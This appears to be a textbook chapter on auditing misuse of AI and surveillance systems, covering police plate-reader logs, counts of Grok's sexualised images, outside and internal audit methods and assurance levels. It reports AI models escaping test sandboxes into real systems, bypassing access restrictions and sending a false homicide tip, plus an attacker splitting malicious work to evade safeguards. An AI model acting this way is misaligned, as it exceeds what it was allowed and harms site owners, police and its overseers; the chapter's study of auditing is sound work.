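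Koebler and Cox of the news site 404 Media used one such log to report *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network* (2025). They found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with an apparent immigration purpose, although the federal immigration agency had no contract with Flock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later analysed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and reported in November 2025 that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

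These counts are minimums, because the researchers could find only the searches where an officer had given a reason like "ICE" or "protest", and many officers wrote only "investigation". How much misuse a keyword search of the reasons detects therefore depends on how candid the officers are.

The reasons that users log for their searches are sometimes more candid than their later explanations. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and recorded the reason as "had an abortion". The sheriff told reporters that deputies were worried about her safety. Documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation published in October showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her.

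Officers with a personal motive are less likely to be honest about why they ran a search. In 2023, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in about four months, giving reasons such as "missing child" and drug investigations. In 2026, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an officer who had allegedly searched for two people's plates 179 times in two months, giving "investigation" as the reason. One of the two people had found the searches on a website that publishes released Flock logs. An internal check only for whether each search had a reason would have passed all 407 searches, and in Sedgwick the chief was the natural person to carry out that check.

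An auditor can do much better with the same log by ignoring the reasons at first. A list of officers who searched for one plate more than about 20 times would have included both men. The auditor can then draw a random sample of searches and check the agency's case files for an investigation involving each car. If all 300 searches in a sample match a real case, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of searches lack one. At an agency that makes 100,000 searches a year, almost 1,000 could still be unjustified, so the auditor also needs the list of repeated searches.

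The log also shows which agencies have been searching. In February 2026, police in Mountain View, California, turned off their cameras after discovering that outside agencies had been searching them without the department's permission. Comparing the agencies in the log with the permitted list each month would have been enough to find this, with no need to judge anyone's motives.

### Misuse that leaves no usable record

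An AI company has no log of what people do with a model they run themselves. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and use it without sending the developer any messages. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million phone SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system used a model on local computers, so it kept working after the ban. Anthropic's logs covered how the consultant built the system but not whom the intelligence service watched with it.

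Some customers of hosted models also have agreements under which the company does not keep their conversations. Businesses have good reasons to want this *zero data retention*, such as protecting medical or legal files. The platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide what its users were asking. An automatic classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but an auditor can't sample the conversations later. The auditor can at least ask what share of traffic is exempt from retention and limit any conclusion about how much misuse there was to the remaining traffic.

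People can also divide their work so that no part of it looks suspicious. An Iranian hacker spread his work over 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of his plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when he broke a project into small web-development tasks. Investigators can in principle reassemble such pieces by linking the accounts, but not when some of the pieces are at another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who used several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third for profile pictures. One provider's auditor would have seen only that provider's part unless the companies shared what they knew, as Anthropic says it did in this case.

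Even a complete log may link a request to the wrong person. The hacker who attacked European political parties used keys stolen from other customers and mixed his requests with theirs, so the log showed his attacks as coming from the owners of the keys. Anthropic also found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Moonshot's model to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. In Anthropic's log, the request came from one of several thousand fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

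## Observing a system from outside without its owner's help

Most log audits depend on a company that shares its records or a law that requires disclosure, as happened with the police searches. Journalists, academics and campaign groups often have neither. They can still observe what a system produces in public, use it themselves, or interview the people it affects.

### Five designs for an outside audit

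In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe five ways to audit a system from outside without its owner's help. They wanted to detect discrimination by internet platforms, and based the methods on studies of racial discrimination in housing that US government economists developed in the 1970s. These methods can also expose misuse, though each suits some kinds of misuse better than others.

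In a *code audit*, the auditor reads the program itself. This suits cases of misuse by the developer. American Airlines, for example, ran a reservation system that ranked its own flights above better ones, until regulators ruled in 1984 that anyone could ask for the ranking criteria. Outsiders rarely get the code unless the owner is forced to release it, and they may not learn much from it. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed about what it did. A model's weights are even harder to read.

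In a *user survey*, the auditor asks people what happened to them, which can reveal misuse that never appears in public. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the child protection group Thorn in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. But a victim may not know which system made the image. People also misremember, or hide what embarrasses them, and Sandvig and colleagues warn that answers to sensitive questions can be wrong up to half the time.

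*Scraping* means collecting public material in bulk with a program. It works well when users' misuse produces something visible, such as spam or fake photographs. The auditor misses whatever is private or already deleted, and can't easily tell what caused a pattern. If sexual images become more common, for example, a filter may have weakened, or more people may be asking for them.

*Test accounts*, or "sock puppets", are accounts run by programs posing as users. An auditor can create two accounts that differ in one respect and see whether the system treats them differently. That could show whether a safeguard protects an account registered to a 13-year-old, or whether a shopping assistant steers certain customers towards one supplier. The auditor learns what the system will do, but not how often real users ask it to. An account with no history may also get unusual treatment, especially if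 the company recognises it as a test.

*Recruited volunteers* perform agreed tasks and send in the results. Their accounts are real and look real, but the volunteers differ from each other in many ways at once and may not resemble typical users. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising, partly because they expected American law to be more lenient toward a paid person than toward a program doing the same thing.

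None of the five is much use for detecting operator misuse. If a police officer searches for a former partner, for example, outsiders can't see the search unless the agency releases its logs.

### Three counts of Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. Users can ask it in a public thread to alter a photograph, and it posts the result there. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

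The images were public, so outsiders could count them. Bouchaud (2026) published a count for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the Times each made their own count.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that could enter the sample | Grok's posts, 25 December to 1 January | Grok's posts, 29 December to 8 January | Grok's posts, 1 to 7 January |
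| Sample | 20,000, with no filter on content | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000 |
| Classification | Google's Gemini model, with 100 images checked by hand | AI-assisted | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand |
| Main finding | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 65% were sexualised | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million in 11 days | 1.8 million in 9 days |
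| Children | 30 images of young people in minimal clothing | 101 sexualised images, scaled up to about 23,000 | Not counted separately |

### How 20,000 images became three million

CCDH multiplied the share it found in its sample by the number of images Grok had posted. If k of n sampled images are sexualised and Grok posted N images altogether, the estimate is

N × k/n

Here the total (N) was about 4.62 million images and the sample (n) was 20,000, so each sampled image represented about 231. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimates. The 12,995 sexualised images in the sample scaled up to 3,002,712, and the 101 of children scaled up to 23,338.

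Those totals look much more exact than they are. One source of error is the luck of the draw. For a share p in a random sample of n, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.66 percentage points for CCDH's 65%, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on far fewer cases. A count of 101 is compatible with a true average of about 82 to 123, so the total could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

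The classifier's mistakes can matter more. If it has detection rate d and false positive rate f, and labels a share s of the images as sexualised, the true share is

(s − f)/(d − f)

Suppose the classifier caught 98% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The true share would then be 62.5%, and the total would fall by about 115,000, nearly four times the sampling margin. Errors like these distort the counts for rare categories even more. A classifier that mistook 1 image in 1,000 for a sexualised child would produce about 20 false cases in this sample, a fifth of the 101, so somebody has to check each of those flags by eye. AI Forensics' check of 100 images gives only modest reassurance about its 53%, because a share measured in such a small sample can be off by ten percentage points by chance.

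The definitions differ too. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its three million would include an image made by an adult who asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini, so it is not a count of images made without consent. The Times counted only women. AI Forensics found 30 images of young people where CCDH found 101 in a sample of the same size, a difference too large to be due to chance. But AI Forensics sampled no posts from after 1 January, when the surge had barely begun, and it looked only for minimal clothing, among images where Gemini had judged someone to be 18 or younger.

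With so many differences, the gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million is not surprising. But by all three counts, at least two-fifths of what Grok posted showed sexualised or scantily dressed people. This could be a marginal use of the system only if all three counts had very large errors.

None of the counts includes images that users make in Grok's app or on its website without posting them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery, people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Those images could not appear in a sample of public posts, so scaling up the sample cannot account for them. The three million is therefore an estimate for Grok's public account only, and the total for Grok as a whole could be much larger.

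### What X and the regulators did next

On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to the app or the website.

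Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. That investigation had not been resolved by 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

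Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still produced intimate images of real people on request after X's restrictions. At random times between 19 February and 27 March, their ten test accounts visited the page that lists Grok's replies and saved the latest conversations, about 20 at a time. Of some 2 million conversations, 51,477 included an image by Grok, and 50,041 of those still had their images when the researchers analysed them. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested an intimate image of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

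The true figure could be well outside that narrow range. Fontana and colleagues think the AI model missed few cases, since it caught about 98% of them in a check of 200 conversations. But the model had flagged half of those conversations, compared with 5% of the full set, so the researchers checked only 100 unflagged ones. Even if none of those 100 had been a miss, the rule of three means that up to 3% of the 47,398 unflagged conversations could be misses. That is about 1,400 more cases, which would put the rate near 6%.

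CCDH's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that X's measures nearly solved the problem. CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request about a real person, and they have no data from before the restrictions. To measure the effect, someone would have to apply one definition to samples from both periods. The later study does show that the abuse continued, on a public account, for weeks after X announced that it had blocked such images.

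### What outsiders can and cannot establish

A company decides what its own reports cover, but outsiders don't have to accept its choice. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". AI Forensics gathered its data on Grok in early January without needing anyone to agree that the chatbot was in scope.

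Outsiders can also find patterns that the company could have acted on. In the Delft sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could have seen this in its own records and easily suspended the nine accounts, though their owners might have come back under other names.

An outsider can also test how a company responds to complaints. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, even though it was evidently able to take images down quickly. A written policy on intimate images would not have revealed this difference in treatment.

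Intent is much harder to establish. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were missing because the company wanted speed, edginess and market value. That may be right, but the image counts would look the same if the engineers had been careless or too few. Better evidence on that point came from internal documents reported by the Washington Post, which put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

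Responsibility is unclear for similar reasons. A public thread shows which account asked for an image, but not who ran the account or whether the same person ran others. The thread also isn't enough to determine how to divide the blame among the user who asked, the company that built the model and the platform that displayed the result. Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blamed its users.

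Outsiders also struggle to tell a missing safeguard from one that failed. A system that produced a harmful image may have had no filter, a filter that missed the image, or a filter that someone had switched off for paying customers. Grok refused requests for bikinis but not leotards, which suggests a rule tied to particular clothes, but an outsider can infer little more than that. To calculate how often the safeguard failed, an auditor would need the number of requests it blocked, and probably only the company's logs contain a full count.

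### The legal position of uninvited auditors

Scraping and using test accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues feared that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In 2020, in a case that Sandvig helped to bring, a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act. A company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok count.

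Researchers can first request access under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to let eligible researchers use public data to study certain risks. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, applied to X in June 2025 to study nudification tools, and Marsh reports that X refused with a standard paragraph. X also turned down the Delft researchers, who then used test accounts. Their university's ethics board approved this, though the researchers accepted that it probably broke X's rules.

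In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X has challenged the fine in court, and Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government sided with X in September. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to give eligible researchers free access and to stop contractually banning them from scraping public data.

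Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X could still block scrapers by technical means. They also show why official access is a poor substitute for independent collection. They used test accounts to record what Instagram displayed during two election campaigns, then looked for the same posts in the research tool of Instagram's owner, Meta. The tool's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of those posts. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable to researchers within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and these are the posts an auditor looking for misuse would most want to see.

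Someone who sends a chatbot harmful requests to see whether it refuses needs different protection from someone who only reads what other people have posted, because the company's systems may flag the tester as an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close those people's accounts for such testing. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics, and researchers who lost an account could appeal.

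In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for testers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports on to every company affected. The shared centre matters for jailbreaks because one that works on a single model often works on competing models.

Both proposals rely largely on companies to volunteer. By late 2026, the European measures had made part of the idea compulsory, but only for access to platform data. Rules adopted in July 2025 also let vetted researchers request a platform's internal data, which they could eventually use to answer some of the questions that public counts leave open. The first requests were only getting under way in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*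 (2026). X's promise about scraping does not help someone who wants to test Grok's safeguards with their own prompts.

Even with a company's permission, outside auditors could not legally test for the worst of the Grok images. Kale and colleagues explain that deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even as a test, and a company can't waive the criminal law. The ban also covers developers, so they either test with harmless substitutes or avoid the subject. Hotlines may hold such material but may not test whether a model can produce it. Police may run these tests but often lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run them under secure conditions.

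## Internal review: what an organisation can find out about itself

An organisation's own staff can get around most of the obstacles that stop outside researchers. They can count the requests that a safeguard blocked, interview the people who run the system, and test it without breaking anyone's terms of service. But they work for the organisation they are examining, so what they find, and what happens to it, depends a good deal on whom they report to.

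### The three lines model

Large companies commonly divide risk control into three "lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the people who build and run the system. At an AI company these include the engineers who maintain a filter and the reviewers who read flagged conversations. The second line is the specialists who set the rules for managing risk and check that the first line follows them, such as a safety team that writes the misuse policy. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine the work of the first two lines and report to the board of directors.

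However sceptical a safety team is, it lacks an auditor's independence. If it chose the score above which a monitor flags an account, it would be judging its own decision when it assessed the monitor. It may also answer to an executive who wants the product released on time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors should be separate from both product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to releasing models. Someone who moves from the safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing safeguards they helped to design.

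### One audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, named after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The procedure was designed to check a new product against a company's ethical principles before launch, but its stages also suit a question about misuse of a running system. Suppose a chatbot company promises that a person will review every account flagged for fraud within 24 hours. Its dashboard shows that this happens 95% of the time, and the auditors want to know whether that figure is accurate.

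In the *scoping* stage, the auditors work out whom the system could harm and what standard it has to meet, and do little work on the system itself. They need to state the standard precisely. For example, they might choose "at least 95% of accounts flagged for fraud get a human review within 24 hours of the first flag", and decide that weekends and large business customers count. If they left these details until later, the review team could argue for whichever definition made its results look best.

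In the *mapping* stage, they find out who handles a flag at each step and interview those people. They also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a safety engineering method for listing how each step could go wrong and what would follow. A flag might never lead to a case. A reviewer might close cases unread to clear a backlog, or find fraud but need a sales manager's permission to suspend a big customer. Raji and colleagues warn that decisions that each make sense locally can together cause a failure. For example, the monitoring team might start flagging more accounts the same month the review team, unaware of this, cuts its weekend shift.

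In the *artifact collection* stage, the auditors list the documents that ought to exist and gather them. For a new product, these include descriptions of the model and its training data. For flagged accounts, they include the monitor's log, the case files, staff rotas and a history of changes to the threshold. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write it. They should take the list of flags from the monitor's log rather than the case files, because a flag that never led to a case appears only in the log.

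*Testing* starts with the timestamps. Suppose the monitor flagged 1,000 accounts last month. Reviewers have dealt with 800 of them, 760 within 24 hours, and the dashboard divides 760 by 800 to get 95%. The other 200 accounts are still in the queue and have all waited longer than a day, so the true figure is 76%. The auditors then read a random sample of 100 of the 760 reviews done within 24 hours. If 30 show no sign that the reviewer opened the conversations, the share of flagged accounts that got a real review in time falls to about 53%. Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The auditors could open accounts that behave like a fraudster's, without warning the reviewers, and time the response.

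In the *reflection* stage, the auditors compare the results with the standard and agree on a plan with the teams concerned. The plan might be to suspend any flagged account that nobody has reviewed after 24 hours, and to repeat the test on a set date. The auditors keep all the documents in one file so that later auditors can check whether the company followed the plan.

This audit would find slow and careless reviews, but finding fraud that the monitor never flagged would require a sample of unflagged records. There is also little direct evidence that SMACTR works. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool for screening child abuse cases, so readers can't tell from the paper what share of real problems it would catch. They point out that aviation, medicine and finance have long used internal audits, but acknowledge that those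 industries have other checks too, which makes it hard to tell how much of their safety is due to internal auditors.

### Choices for an AI company

Gomez and colleagues consider four choices that a leading AI company would face when setting up an internal audit team. They draw mostly on auditing standards and other industries, because they found little evidence that anyone audits how AI companies manage risk across the whole organisation.

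The company first has to choose what to audit. An audit of the *model* examines its dangerous abilities, refusals and filters. This gives the most direct evidence of what a wrongdoer could do, but it is expensive, and the results go out of date as people find new jailbreaks. An audit of the surrounding *systems* covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response, as in the flagged accounts example. Its findings last longer, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. A systems audit can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

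An audit of *governance* examines who can approve a release, who can stop one, and what the board hears about. It is the cheapest of the three and its findings stay valid longest, but an organisation with good policies on paper may not follow them in practice. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited.

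The next choice is who does the audits. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may see their audits as "marking one's own homework". A hired firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company consulting services, and the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture the most flexible option, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audits in 2018 and did most of them itself by 2024.

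Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI than for most industries. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an audit of a model's safeguards could be three releases out of date before the next one. Quarterly audits would fix that, but they take time from the safety staff whose work they are meant to improve. A company could instead audit governance annually, run automated checks on its monitoring systems continuously, and carry out a quick review of six to eight weeks after a serious surprise. The 24-hour figure for flagged accounts is easy to automate once somebody has defined it properly.

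The last choice is what the auditors may see. The table applies Gomez and colleagues' four types of information to the flagged accounts.

| Type of information | Examples | What the auditors can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Misuse policy, organisation chart, board minutes | What the company promises and who is responsible |
| Procedural | Reviewers' manual, rules for ranking flags | Whether the process would keep the promise if staff followed it |
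| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff do follow it |
| Technical | Monitor's log, timestamps | How many accounts got a review in time |

Companies have good reason to restrict some technical information, such as a model's weights, which a thief could use to do great harm. But an audit of flagged accounts does not need the weights, so that risk does not justify withholding the monitor's log. If the company withholds the log anyway, the auditors should state that their conclusion gives only limited assurance.

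### What companies have committed to

Few AI companies have promised to have internal auditors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

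Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Technical difficulty does not seem to explain these gaps. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, but the median score was 20%.

The scores measure only written commitments. A company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention, or may neglect the ones it promised. The frameworks also deal with catastrophes, so a company with a low score could still be good at catching ordinary fraud. A low score is still a concern, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Those fines could make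 companies keep their promises but also encourage them to promise less.

Outside review is more common than internal audit but usually narrow. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies hire specialists to test particular models for dangerous abilities and get their information security certified. Neither the tests nor the certification would reveal that a company was leaving a fifth of its flagged accounts in a queue.

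The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may push companies further. Signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment, so the code does not require a separate audit team.

The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in late 2025. The clearest change at Anthropic since then is that it publishes more about itself. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of the company's models acting against human wishes. The company published two reviews with it, one by colleagues at the company and one by METR. By late 2026 it was issuing risk reports every three to six months, along with separate accounts of incidents. Readers can now check more of its reasoning, but the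 company still chooses what to investigate and what to publish.

### How Anthropic found its own incidents late

Some of those accounts describe how the company missed problems. They concern the behaviour of AI models, not misuse by people, but Anthropic, like a misuse auditor, had to search its own records for something nobody had reported.

Anthropic began searching transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

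The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August because they were collecting files for METR, which Anthropic had engaged for an initial eight weeks to carry out an independent review. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. It had gone undetected for about seven months, and a search for this kind of incident had not found it.

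Anthropic then widened its search, scanning 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. A search that catches slightly less than half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The company also knew about the four when it designed the search, and Claude may have the same blind spots as the Claude models whose transcripts it reviewed.

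The earlier failure was a mapping error, since even the most careful reviewer could not have found an incident in transcripts that were not included in the review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two related weaknesses. The company's monitoring had not properly covered tests of its models, particularly tests run by other organisations, and staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A misuse team could easily have both problems, because its monitor might not cover a new product and its reviewers see false alarms all day.

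On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considered much less severe. Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

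The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. Anthropic may have found the tip well before it told the police, so 81 days is the longest that detection could have taken. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but the police also had no reason to complain. A company that waits for complaints would not have learned of the incident.

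Once Anthropic knew about these problems, it could act on them directly, whereas an outside auditor could only have recommended changes. Anthropic paused some of its cybersecurity tests and installed a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. After the October cases, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

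### When to rely on an internal audit

Internal audits work best against user misuse, which the company usually wants to stop. Its auditors can follow a case from the first flag to the ban, then return a month later to see whether the fix worked. Raji and colleagues add that outside audits tend to come after a product's release, when people may already have suffered harm, while an internal auditor can object before launch.

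Auditors may still hesitate to criticise a team if they have friends on it or hope to work for its manager one day. Reporting to the board protects them only if the board, not the chief executive, decides their pay and whether they are dismissed. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management.

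Even honest auditors may share their colleagues' assumptions. If everyone in the company believes a product is too dull to attract criminals, the auditors will probably leave it out of their plan too. It helps to bring in an outside specialist and to compare the plan with misuse that other companies have reported. That comparison depends on companies publishing what they find, and most internal findings stay private. A company that fixes a jailbreak without disclosing it may leave its competitors' customers exposed to the same attack.

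Internal audits can also catch operator misuse, but they are of little use when the suspect runs the organisation, like the police chief in Sedgwick who tracked his former girlfriend. If a chief executive told engineers to make a chatbot secretly favour a political ally, the auditors would have to ask those engineers for the evidence and take it to a board that the chief executive might dominate. Gomez and colleagues note that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in founder-led companies, which include several AI developers. Internal auditors can help most by making sure in advance that no executive can delete the logs and that staff can report their suspicions to someone outside the company.

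## Audits by outside bodies: access, independence and record

An outside auditor does not depend on the chief executive for a job, so they can pursue misuse that an internal auditor would hesitate to raise. But the company usually decides whether to let them in, which records they see and whether to act on their findings. It also tends to choose and pay them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors may both conclude that a company's fraud controls work, even if one spent three weeks testing a chatbot and the other spent a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell such conclusions apart. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and access and takes less on trust. The table gives their January 2026 estimates.

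| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already piloted |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
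| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring, any member of staff | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; all of the above, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way round the checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

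The costs are rough guesses, and Brundage and colleagues dated the top two levels on the assumption that companies and funders would soon invest heavily. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, so they can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. A level 3 audit should expose most deliberate concealment.

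### Why only the highest level can rule out deception

Suppose a company secretly runs a copy of its chatbot without safeguards for one well-paying customer, who uses it for fraud. A level 1 auditor tests only the versions the company supplies, which do not include the secret copy. The auditor therefore reports in good faith that the chatbot refuses to help with fraud.

A level 2 auditor also checks that the tested model is the one the public uses, by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. This would catch a company that submitted a specially well-behaved model for testing. It wouldn't reveal the secret copy, because the public doesn't use that copy. The auditor would find it only if it appeared in a sample of logs or somebody mentioned it in an interview.

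At level 3, the auditor can look at any system and compare the company's computing power with what its known products need. A secret copy of a system has to run on some computer, so to hide it the company would have to falsify its records of computing power or tamper with the monitoring. A level 3 auditor assumes that the company has done neither.

Level 4 drops that assumption. The auditors use hardware that produces evidence of what it is running, and logs that reveal later changes. They take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, inspect buildings at short notice and reward employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow some of these methods from arms control, where each country expects the other to cheat if it can.

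They write that auditors at this level could rule out "materially significant deception", but accept that no verification method gives an absolute guarantee. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described would be hard to rule out even at this level, because verification would have to start before training and cover the random numbers used in it.

### Two visits inside AI companies

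*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an *embedded assessment* as an audit in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Inspectors already work this way at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. AI companies have hosted two such assessments, and both were far smaller than level 3 would require.

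In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

The second followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total.

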